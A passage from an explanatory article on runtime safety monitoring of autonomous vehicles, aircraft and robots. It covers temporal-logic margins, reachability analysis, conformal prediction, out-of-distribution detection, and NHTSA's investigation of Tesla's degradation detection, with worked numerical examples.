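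They also compare RTLola with handwritten pseudocode for the rule that three successive altimeter readings must increase within a second of a command to climb. The rule takes six lines in RTLola and 41 in the pseudocode. The pseudocode also has a bug that causes a false alarm when an aircraft climbs promptly and levels off before the second ends, because each new reading overwrites the record of success.

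Aircraft developers have used these languages on real machines. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes how specifications were translated into a hardware monitor for the German Aerospace Center's unmanned aircraft. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on three years of work with Volocopter, a maker of electric aircraft. The team ran monitors on log files, then with simulated systems, then on the aircraft's own hardware, and finally on test flights of a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. Each monitor ran in at least two of these stages, but not all were used in test flights. The specifications stayed stable throughout, but the connections between monitor and aircraft had to change at every stage.

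Some criteria depend on information that the aircraft doesn't carry. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks up obstacles in a database during flight. When the data contained 1.7 million power-line poles, a general-purpose database took 250 seconds to process a flight with 190 look-ups, while a data structure designed for spatial search took 3 milliseconds. The monitor keeps running if a look-up fails, but the engineer has to specify what should happen then.

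All these formulas treat a sensor reading as the true value. If a gap sensor can be wrong by 0.8 m, a reading of 6.5 m means the real gap lies between 5.7 and 7.3 m, and the monitor cannot determine whether the criterion holds. Taking more readings may not resolve this. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) separates constant calibration error from random error that differs with each reading. In its example, a warehouse robot estimates its position by adding up its movements, and the monitor raises an alarm if at least 65% of the range of possible positions lies beyond the boundary. At two points on the robot's path the share was below 65%, so the monitor raised no alarm. A later analysis of the whole path proved a violation, because no single calibration error could have kept the robot inside the boundary at both points.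 The onboard monitor missed this because it checked each moment separately to limit memory use.

### When the monitor receives pixels

With a camera, a neural network has to find the pedestrian in the image and estimate the distance before any monitor can compute the margin, gap − 6. The margin can be precise but wrong if the distance estimate is off. If the network misses the pedestrian, the monitor has no gap from which to compute a margin. Two papers from May 2026 avoid the usual chain of detectors in different ways.

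Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace physical quantities with similarity between images. An encoder, a neural network trained in advance, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to have embeddings that lie close together. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor computes the distance from the current image to the nearest reference:

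d(t) = min over references r of ‖z(t) − r‖

Here z(t) is the embedding of the current image. The monitor classifies the situation as present if d(t) is at most a threshold ε, and the margin is ε − d(t). "Always", "eventually" and the other operators work as before.

In one example, the reference images show a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and the rule is that the gripper must never hold one. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With a threshold of 0.409, the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The fourth frame, where the gripper has grasped the object, violates the rule.

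Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold in two ways, using recordings in which the truth is known. One way maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases detected) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The other aims to miss few real cases and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method explained in the next section.

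The first test of the method used 100 simulated runs of a car that had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. For reaching the goal, the F1 score was 0.85. The second threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the zone around the obstacle, which is more relevant to safety, the F1 score was 0.80 and precision was only 0.69, so about three in ten detections were false. The second threshold did not improve recall there. The monitor was correct in 96.5% of frames, but that figure overstates its performance because the car was rarely near the obstacle.

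The method averaged an F1 score of 0.817 on three simulated robot-arm tasks, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two existing methods that also use embeddings. Its scores ranged from 0.593 for sorting coloured blocks to 0.961 for picking up and placing an object. On five recordings of real robots, the method averaged 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small general-purpose vision-language model. The method identified the correct order of events in four of the five recordings. The correct answers for this last test came from the robot's gripper sensor, so a simple formula based on that sensor would have scored perfectly.

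The approach suits conditions that are easy to show in an image but hard to measure, such as whether a gripper is holding something. It suits the shuttle's criterion less well, because nobody can convert a margin of 0.006 into metres, and the engineer would need reference images in which a pedestrian 5.9 m away looks reliably different from one 6.1 m away.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) keep the criterion in physical quantities. They train a network to estimate safety margins directly from images, then subtract an allowance for the network's errors. If the result is zero or more, the monitor reports "safe". Otherwise it reports "uncertain", never a definite violation.

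Their main aim is to let operators change the rules without training a new network. They use formulas about the recent past, such as "front clearance has been sufficient for the last 16 steps", so the monitor doesn't have to wait for future readings. They compare two designs, both with seven basic conditions:

- The rolling monitor estimates the seven current margins at each step, stores them and computes "always" and "eventually" from the stored values.
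- The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the margins of 70 ready-made statements, one for each combination of seven conditions, "always" or "eventually", and five time windows.

An operator can then combine the stored or ready-made values with "and" and "or". This works because taking a minimum or maximum never enlarges an error. If every estimate is within 0.5 of the truth, the margin of any combination is also within 0.5.

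The designs behave differently over long periods. In a simulated crossing with three pedestrians, the rolling monitor needed an allowance of 0.21 for a front-clearance rule over one step and 2.25 over 16 steps, because a single bad estimate in the window can distort the minimum. The semantic-basis monitor needed 0.33 over one step and 0.56 over 16. The rule held almost all the time over 16 steps, but the rolling monitor certified 60% of moments as safe and the semantic-basis monitor certified 87%.

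Hoxha and colleagues also used 567 test scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Both monitors met their target of estimating a correct lower bound on the margin at 90% or more of randomly chosen moments. A monitor can meet that target and still often be wrong when a safety rule is broken. For one safety-critical rule, which held 96% of the time, the semantic-basis monitor certified 85% of moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. But it also certified as safe 32% of the moments when the rule was broken, compared with 10% for the rolling monitor.

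A stricter calibration, which requires the bound to hold throughout a scene, removed these false certificates. It also reduced the share of moments that the semantic-basis monitor could certify for that rule from 85% to 52%. For a combination of three safety-critical rules that truly held 34% of the time, the share fell to zero, which would leave the shuttle no grounds to keep moving.

The Waymo test used small bird's-eye images rendered from the recorded traffic data, not camera images. It therefore omitted the step that makes pixels difficult to work with, which is finding people in a cluttered street scene.

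### Criteria that resist formalisation

Some requirements are hard to write down even with perfect sensors. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the many features that can describe a signal's behaviour and partly to the large differences in what the available languages can express. Schirmer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for aircraft, finding that no language they examined covers every kind of rule they wanted. For example, the rule "There must always be an emergency landing site within one kilometre" needs a language that can describe space as well as time.

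Other requirements are too vague to state precisely in any language. For example, a city might require delivery robots to be considerate to pedestrians. Engineers can replace this with limits that a monitor can check, on approach speed, minimum gaps and the width of pavement left free. But a robot may satisfy all of them and still frighten a blind pedestrian by approaching silently from behind. An operator can look for such cases in recordings and complaints, and add a new rule when a pattern appears. Until then, scoring well on these limits is weak evidence that a robot is considerate.

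### Formulas that miss the hazard

A formula can be precise, easy to check and still leave out the danger. The shuttle's 6 m gap is right only at 5 m/s. At 10 m/s, the same reaction time and brakes need 5 + 10 = 15 m, plus the spare metre. At a stop, on the other hand, the shuttle would break the rule whenever someone walked past its front. A better criterion includes the speed v:

always (gap ≥ 1 + 0.5v + v²/10)

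This gives 6 m at 5 m/s, 16 m at 10 m/s and 1 m at a standstill.

The braking rule has two gaps. First, an "if" rule is satisfied whenever its condition is false, so if the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian within 20 m, the monitor finds no violation while the shuttle drives on. The designer needs a separate check on the sensing. Second, the rule accepts a brief touch of the brakes once a second. To exclude that, the designer can require braking to start within a second and continue until the shuttle has stopped or the obstacle has gone.

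A formula can also measure the wrong quantity altogether. For the hazard in Tallinn, a robot in the path of a bus, the criterion has to compare two times instead of checking a gap:

always (entering the road → vehicle arrival time − robot clearing time ≥ 2)

In an illustrative case, a robot takes 4.2 seconds to cross a 7 m road at 6 km/h, and a bus 60 m away travelling at 50 km/h arrives in 4.3 seconds. The margin is 4.3 − 4.2 − 2 = −1.9 seconds, so the robot should wait at the kerb. The rule still depends on detecting the bus.

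Engineers can look for such omissions before release. The Volocopter project began by running its monitors on logs that satisfied the specification and logs that violated it, which shows whether a formula means what its author intended. To find out whether the formula covers the hazard, engineers need records of accidents and near misses, including those of other operators. If the margin stays positive up to a collision, the formula is missing something. Engineers can also search in simulation for collisions in which every margin stays positive.

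## Predicting a violation before it happens

The shuttle's speed-dependent gap leaves time to stop because its formula includes the reaction time and the braking distance. Many criteria have no such allowance. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 5 m of the runway centreline while taxiing. A monitor that measures 5.1 m reports the violation correctly, but the aircraft may already be heading off the runway. If a person has to take over, the response takes longer. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) assume that a driver needs at least three seconds to take control at 30 mph, and a car covers about 40 m in that time.

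A predictive monitor estimates the safety margin over the next few seconds. It can compute every state the system could enter, or forecast a likely course and allow for errors in the forecast. A stricter threshold, such as 3 m, is a poor substitute. It would trigger an alert for an aircraft that is 3.5 m off the line and steering back, but not for one that is 2 m off and drifting outwards at 1 m/s, which will break the rule in three seconds.

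### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system could enter within a given period. A state is a list of quantities such as position, heading and speed. If no reachable state is dangerous and the model of the system is accurate, the system is safe for that period. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that repeat this computation in every control cycle. Such a monitor hands control to a fallback controller if any reachable state is dangerous, or if the system might enter a state from which the fallback could no longer recover.

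The method needs a model of how the system moves. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, write it as:

dx/dt = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state, u is the control command, and w is a disturbance that covers differences between the model and the real system. Engineers have to set bounds on w, because an unlimited disturbance could push the system anywhere. They also need bounds on how other road users can move.

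Suppose the shuttle plans to continue at 5 m/s, but slopes and its load could change its acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way. A pedestrian 20 m ahead can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction.

| Time | Farthest the shuttle could get | Nearest the pedestrian could be | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5.25 m | 18.5 m | 13.25 m |
| 2 s | 11 m | 17 m | 6 m |
| 3 s | 17.25 m | 15.5 m | none |

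A monitor with a three-second horizon would raise an alert here, but a collision would require the pedestrian to walk straight at the shuttle while the shuttle sped up and never braked. If the pedestrian stands still and the shuttle holds its speed, the gap after three seconds is still 5 m. The method is over-cautious because it counts every possible state, however unlikely. The monitor would avoid many such alerts by checking whether the shuttle could still stop if it began to brake in the next cycle.

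The computation also makes the prediction more cautious. When a vehicle turns, its possible positions form a curved region, which software usually encloses in a simple shape such as a box. The corners of the box contain positions that the vehicle cannot reach, but the next step of the computation starts from the whole box, so the excess grows with every step. Jäger and colleagues describe this "wrapping effect" and some shapes that fit more closely. A Taylor model, for example, follows the curve with a polynomial and adds an interval for the remaining error. Closer fits take longer to compute, and on board the result might arrive after the controller has sent its next command, so engineers usually compute them before deployment.

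Gould and colleagues use boxes but limit the excess. A path can leave a box only through one of its faces, so their software computes only how fast the states on each face could move outwards. This takes about twice as long as simulating a single path. They built the method into a planner rather than a separate monitor, and the planner rejects any manoeuvre whose boxes contain an unsafe state. It reduced safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation and drove a model racing car without crashes. The safety guarantee holds only up to the chosen horizon and only while disturbances stay within their assumed bounds, so ice slicker than the engineers allowed for would invalidate it.

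### Forecasting the safety margin

A learned forecaster is a neural network trained on recorded runs, so it needs no equations of motion. Sharifi and colleagues propose a network that takes in recent safety margins, recent outputs of the learned component being monitored, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It produces a probability distribution for the safety margin at each of the next few seconds.

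The method uses the component's outputs and not its internal workings, because companies that assemble vehicles often buy such components from suppliers and cannot see inside them. It predicts violations by the whole system rather than mistakes by the component, since many mistakes are harmless. For example, a car that takes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck is in no danger if it keeps a safe distance.

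Sharifi and colleagues tested four types of network in simulation, on an aircraft that taxis by camera (1,996 runs of about 200 seconds each) and a lane-keeping car (175 much shorter runs). The table shows the results of the best network, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, for forecasts three seconds ahead. The median forecast is the middle of the predicted distribution. The pessimistic forecast is the value that the margin has a 99.5% chance of exceeding, according to the network.

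| Rule | Violations predicted (median) | Alerts correct (median) | Violations predicted (pessimistic) | Alerts correct (pessimistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 98.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the centre of the track | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The pessimistic forecast missed far fewer violations but raised many more false alarms. For the heading rule, about seven in ten alerts were false.

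The results for the centreline rule probably overstate how well the method predicts violations. In many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m to one side of the centreline, so a network could score well by predicting that an existing violation would continue. The test data also came from the later parts of the same runs as the training data, so the results don't show how the network would perform in new scenarios. Violations of the centreline rule occurred in the test data of 52% of runs. They should be much rarer in service, and false alarms would then make up a larger share of alerts.

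Looking 12 seconds ahead generally made the predictions less accurate. The best network was fast enough, taking about 2 milliseconds per forecast at either horizon. But Sharifi and colleagues ran it on a data-centre graphics processor, and an on-board computer would probably be slower.

### Correcting a forecast with conformal prediction

The 99.5% in the pessimistic forecast is the network's own estimate, and it may be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects a forecast by using its errors on runs that played no part in training. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied it to safety margins in signal temporal logic. The procedure has five steps:

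1. Train a forecaster on one set of recorded runs.
2. Use it to forecast the safety margin in K other runs, called calibration runs, at the same point in each run.
3. Subtract the true margin from the forecast margin in each calibration run. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the error in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the correction C. The brackets mean "round up".
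5. In operation, declare the system safe only if the forecast margin minus C is positive.

With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. Suppose this error is 0.9 m. If the shuttle's forecast margin is 1.4 m, the corrected margin is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 m, and the monitor declares the shuttle safe. A forecast margin of 0.7 m gives a corrected margin of −0.2 m, so the monitor does not declare the shuttle safe, although a violation may still be unlikely.

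If the new run is comparable to the 99 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are ranked, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds regardless of the forecaster's quality, but a poor forecaster makes C larger and the monitor more cautious.

Very small failure probabilities require many calibration runs. The position in step 4 must not exceed K, so there must be at least 1/δ − 1 runs, which is 19 for a failure probability of 5%, 999 for 0.1% and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer runs, the correction is infinite and the monitor can never declare the system safe.

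Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and a δ of 0.05, the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and no run that the monitor classified as safe broke the altitude rule.

They also tested two lane-keeping controllers on a simulated car, with two rules and only 200 calibration runs for each controller. In four tests of 100 runs each, the bound held in 95, 95, 98 and 92 runs. If the true rate were 95%, a test would give 92 or lower about one time in eight. The monitor wrongly declared four runs safe across all four tests.

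The procedure above corrects the margin directly, so it doesn't show which part of a complicated rule is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues describe an alternative that bounds the predicted state at every future time step and then computes the worst margin within those bounds. This shows which part is at risk, but it divides δ among the time steps. For the F-16, each of the 200 steps received a failure probability of 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the correction at each step was the largest error in the calibration set.

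### What the guarantee covers

The 95% is an average over new runs and over possible sets of calibration runs. The true rate varies from one set of 99 calibration runs to another, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Using more calibration runs reduces this variation.

The average can also hide dangerous situations, and more runs do not solve this problem. Suppose nine in ten of the shuttle's runs take place on quiet streets and the rest at busy crossings. If the bound holds in 99% of the runs on quiet streets but only 59% of those at busy crossings, it still holds in 95% of runs overall.

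The 95% guarantee limits missed violations, where the monitor declares a run safe and a violation follows, to 5% of all runs, not 5% of "safe" verdicts. If the monitor declares only one run in ten safe, up to half of those verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

Finally, the guarantee applies to one check at a fixed point in each run, while a real monitor may check ten times a second. Engineers can cover all the checks by calibrating on the largest error in each run, but the monitor then certifies fewer moments as safe, as in the Waymo test of Hoxha and colleagues. The size of the drop depends on the monitor's design. For a rule about clearance in front of the car over 16 steps, the share of moments certified as safe fell from 85.5% to 40.7% for the semantic-basis monitor, but only from 74.4% to 65.5% for the rolling monitor.

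### When conditions differ from calibration

The ranking argument fails if new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs. Suppose engineers calibrate the shuttle's monitor in dry weather. In rain the shuttle takes longer to stop than the forecaster predicts, so far more than 5% of the errors may exceed 0.9 m. The monitor still subtracts 0.9 m and classifies the shuttle as safe. Updating the controller, or calibrating in a simulator and then driving on a street, can cause the same problem.

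Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, propose a larger correction that stays valid as long as the change in conditions is no greater than a set limit, ε. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. With this measure, their formulas reduce to taking the error in position:

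⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With 99 calibration runs, a δ of 0.05 and an ε of 0.03, C becomes the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If that error is 1.5 m, a forecast margin of 1.4 m is no longer enough for the monitor to declare the shuttle safe. Once ε reaches 0.05, no amount of calibration data produces a finite correction, because the new conditions alone could cause large errors with 5% probability, which is all the failure probability that δ allows.

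That limit is easy to reach. Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to carry a box past a human inspector at moderate speed. They moved the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions and estimated ε at 0.051. They could still compute a correction for their 80% target, but a guarantee of 95% would have been impossible. In a simpler example based on the F-16, they increased the random variation in altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet. The direct method then reached its 80% target only with the larger correction.

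Choosing ε is difficult in practice. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for the robot arm by comparing 800 runs from the old conditions with 800 from the new, but an operator rarely has hundreds of runs from conditions the system has not yet met. Zhao and colleagues also suggest treating ε as a setting to tune, but the guarantee then depends on whether the chosen value is large enough.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to calibration runs that are more probable under the new conditions than under the old ones. It uses this weighting to learn temporal-logic rules from data, but the same weighting could be applied to a monitor's errors. Estimating the weights requires some data from the new conditions. If only a few calibration runs resemble those conditions, the correction depends mainly on those few and may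 have to be very large.

A larger allowance for error also leads to earlier interventions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that computes the worst safety margin over all the paths within the enlarged bounds and triggers a safety override if that margin is negative. If engineers allow for a larger change in conditions, the monitor has to check more paths and will more often interrupt runs that would have stayed safe.

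## Recognising degraded sensing and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers who calibrated the shuttle's monitor in dry weather can prepare a larger correction for rain, but the shuttle has to detect the rain to apply it. It also has to detect low sun in the camera, mud on the lens, and streets unlike any in its training data. In all these cases, the perception software may keep estimating the gap to the nearest pedestrian, and the safety margin computed from that estimate will look normal.

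A monitor can't measure the error in that estimate directly, because it doesn't have the true gap to compare the estimate with. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a monitor for an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre of a runway. The paper notes that all the monitor's signals come from the system itself, so none contains the true position. Monitors therefore look for indirect signs of trouble in the sensor data, the network's behaviour, or the difference between current inputs and the training data.

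### Sensor health and disagreement between sensors

The checks that need the least computation run on the raw data before a neural network processes it. Software can check whether frames arrive on time and whether successive frames are identical, which suggests that the camera has frozen. It can also count the pixels that are saturated, meaning at maximum brightness.

Suppose the shuttle's camera produces images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and the low sun saturates a disc 124 pixels across. The disc covers about 12,000 pixels, or 2% of the image, so a check that raises an alert when 5% of the image is saturated would miss it. But the disc could completely hide a pedestrian 20 m away, who may be only 85 pixels tall. A check limited to the part of the image that shows the path ahead would be more likely to detect the problem. Fog is harder to detect because it lowers the contrast gradually, and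 each frame still looks like a valid picture of a dull day.

Health checks find only the faults that engineers thought to list, but comparing two sensors can also reveal faults that nobody listed. Suppose the camera software estimates a gap of 15 m, with an error standard deviation of 1 m, while a radar measures 11 m, with an error standard deviation of 0.3 m. If both sensors are working normally, their difference should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04 m. The actual difference of 4 m is 3.8 times that, which is unlikely to be chance.

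A threshold of three standard deviations would still produce frequent false alarms. With normally distributed errors, about one comparison in 370 exceeds it by chance, or one every 37 seconds at ten comparisons a second. Designers can require three successive disagreements before the monitor raises an alert. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every two months of continuous driving. Successive errors tend to be similar, so the real improvement is smaller. The two extra readings take 0.2 seconds, during which the shuttle travels another metre.

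A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can show which, unless two of the three fail for the same reason. For example, two cameras facing the same sunset may both wrongly report an empty road.

### Uncertainty in the model

Many neural networks attach a probability to each output, such as "pedestrian, 97%". This figure is a poor warning signal on its own because networks can assign high probabilities to wrong answers, including for images unlike any in their training data.

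A common alternative is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) popularised the method. Each network starts from different random weights, so the networks tend to agree on inputs where the training data determined the answer and to differ elsewhere.

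Suppose five networks estimate the gap to a pedestrian. On a clear day, their estimates are 11.8, 12.1, 12.0, 11.9 and 12.2 m. In glare, they are 6, 14, 9, 19 and 12 m. The average is 12 m in both cases, so a monitor that used only the average would compute the same margin of 6 m above the shuttle's minimum gap. The standard deviation is 0.16 m on the clear day and about 5 m in the glare, and a monitor can use the larger value to trigger a slowdown.

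An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times the computing power of one. The networks are also trained on the same data, so they can make the same mistake. If the data contained no pedestrians lying on the ground, all five may confidently classify one as a bag. If all five miss the pedestrian entirely, there are no estimates to compare.

### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise inputs that differ from the training data. One method measures the distance between embeddings, as Kapoor and colleagues did, but uses the training images as references. A large distance then means the input is unfamiliar.

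Sometimes a much simpler quantity than an embedding can reveal a gap in the training data. He and Schumann analysed a training set for the runway system made up of typical runs along the runway from various starting positions. The set covered normal operation well but contained no cases of the aircraft entering the runway halfway along. A monitor with access to the aircraft's position could flag such an entry without examining the image.

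A single image gives limited evidence of a general change. SafeML, a method that Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, compares a recent window of inputs with the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_recent(x)|

Here F_train(x) is the share of training inputs with a value of x or less, and F_recent(x) is the same share for the recent window. D runs from 0, when the two distributions match, to 1, when they don't overlap. In this invented example, the value is the average brightness of each image from the shuttle's camera, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the recent window contains 50 images.

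| Brightness at or below | 60 | 100 | 140 | 180 | 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Share of recent images | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If no larger difference occurs between these points, D is 0.40. With a very large training set and 50 independent recent images, D would exceed about 0.19 by chance only one time in twenty, so the recent images are clearly brighter. With ten images the threshold would be 0.41, and a D of 0.40 would not be significant.

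SafeML applies this comparison to each class of object separately. Before release, developers store the distribution of each feature for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". During operation, the software collects a window of inputs and groups them by the labels the classifier assigns, because the true labels are unknown. It then computes the distances between the distributions in each group and the stored ones for that class. If the distances are small, the system keeps using the classifier's output. If they are moderate, it can collect more data, and if they are large, it can refer the decision to a person. Aslansefat and colleagues tested the method on artificial data sets and records of attacks on computer networks, so their results don't show how well it would work on a vehicle.

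Successive images from a vehicle are strongly correlated. Fifty frames at ten per second show five seconds of one street, which will almost always differ from a training set that covers a whole city. If the shuttle kept one image every ten seconds, the frames would vary more, but a window of 50 would take more than eight minutes to fill. Window comparisons are therefore better suited to dusk, a dirty lens or slow drift over weeks than to sudden glare. They also rely on the classifier's own labels, which is a weakness because a classifier that misses pedestrians in the sun adds no examples of them to the window.

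### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All these distances measure novelty, but an operator mainly wants to know whether the output is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) argues that novelty is a poor proxy for error and proposes judging monitors by how well they reject incorrect outputs, a task it calls out-of-model-scope detection.

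The table illustrates the argument with invented counts for 10,000 images. The network is wrong on 1% of familiar images and 15% of unfamiliar ones.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 8,910 images: no alert needed | 90 images: a novelty detector misses the error |
| Unfamiliar input | 850 images: a novelty detector raises a needless alert | 150 images: a novelty detector catches the error |

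Even a novelty detector that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images predicts the network's errors poorly here. It flags all 1,000 unfamiliar images, but the network handles 850 of them correctly. It also misses 90 of the 240 errors, or 37.5%, because they occur on familiar images.

In experiments on widely used image data sets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good novelty scores can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by these scores doesn't identify the one that is best at detecting errors. Many monitors learn what is normal from the network's training data, including images that the network gets wrong. The researchers found that removing those images first produced better monitors.

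An unfamiliar input is also harder to define than a wrong output. If the training data contain pedestrians and umbrellas but few pedestrians with umbrellas, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a pedestrian with an umbrella is a new kind of input. But someone who reviews the recording afterwards can tell whether the network detected the person.

Novelty detection is still useful for conditions the system has never met. Developers have no examples of errors from those conditions with which to train or calibrate an error detector, and a low error rate in testing is weak evidence of how the system will perform in them. A system that recognises such conditions can slow down before anyone knows how often it fails there. Slowing the shuttle is an acceptable response to a lack of evidence, but a monitor that also treats every familiar input as safe will miss errors like the 90 in the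 table.

A wrong output does not always endanger the system. He and Schumann compared two networks for the runway system. The first was slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline, and the second made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. In simulation, the aircraft steered satisfactorily with either network because the controller tolerated the errors. He and Schumann propose mapping, before release, the conditions in which each network performs well, and storing the results as temporal-logic rules. A monitor could then use these rules during taxiing to switch to the network that suits the current conditions. The map's accuracy depends on the simulation, and each simulated run takes about three minutes, which limits how many conditions engineers can explore.

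### Failure detection for learned robot policies

Robot controllers that turn images directly into movements pose a further difficulty, because there is often no single correct output to compare with. For example, a robot arm can reach around a cup on the left or the right. Many recent versions of these controllers are generative, meaning they sample one movement from many plausible ones, so two samples can differ widely even when nothing is wrong.

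*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares successive plans instead. A policy usually plans several steps ahead and replans before it has finished, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If the distribution of plans changes sharply from one moment to the next, the robot is probably behaving erratically. This check misses failures where the plans are consistent but wrong, such as wiping a clean part of the table. To catch those, a second check uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two checks detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

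Developers usually have far more recordings of successful runs than of failures. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore build a detector from successful runs alone. They reduce the policy's inputs and outputs to a single score at each moment and use conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the task. Scores from a network trained for the purpose were mostly more reliable than those calculated directly from the policy's outputs.

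Such a calibration gives a different guarantee from the one for safety margins in the previous section. Suppose developers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and use the largest of these as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failures.

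Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, address the confusion between novelty and error. Their monitor computes two scores and raises an alarm only if both are high over a short period:

- The novelty score uses two neural networks. One has fixed random settings, and the other learns to imitate it on the training data. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the difference between the two outputs indicates novelty.
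- The uncertainty score measures how widely the policy's sampled movements are spread.

A new tablecloth may raise the first score even when the robot can still act correctly. A choice between two good paths around a cup may raise the second, even in a familiar scene. In five simulated and real environments, combining the scores distinguished real failures from harmless novelty better than earlier methods and predicted failures earlier. However, because the monitor requires both signs, it raises no alarm when a robot is confident in a wrong action.

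*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) is a detector for general-purpose robot models that follow written instructions. It uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the task will fail. Unlike the detectors trained only on successes, it was trained on both successful and failed runs. Gu and colleagues found that it also worked on tasks absent from its training data, because signs of failure inside the model were similar enough across tasks.

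These methods predict whether a robot will complete its task, which is a performance measure. A robot can hit someone's arm and still put the cup on the shelf, so operators who use these methods for safety need separate criteria for contact, force and distance to people.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether Tesla's cars detect when their cameras no longer provide a clear enough view. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes. The human driver remains responsible and has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. An open investigation is not a finding that the system is defective.

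NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. It cited four crashes with FSD engaged in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026 and extended it to 3.2 million vehicles. It counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more incidents for review.

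The agency's investigation narrowed over those 17 months. The first document described the problem as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the problem under investigation was the failure of a runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

Tesla introduced this monitor in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar from its sensing system and rely on cameras alone. Its cars could no longer compare the cameras with a forward sensor of a different type, so the monitor had to detect glare or fog mainly from the degraded images themselves.

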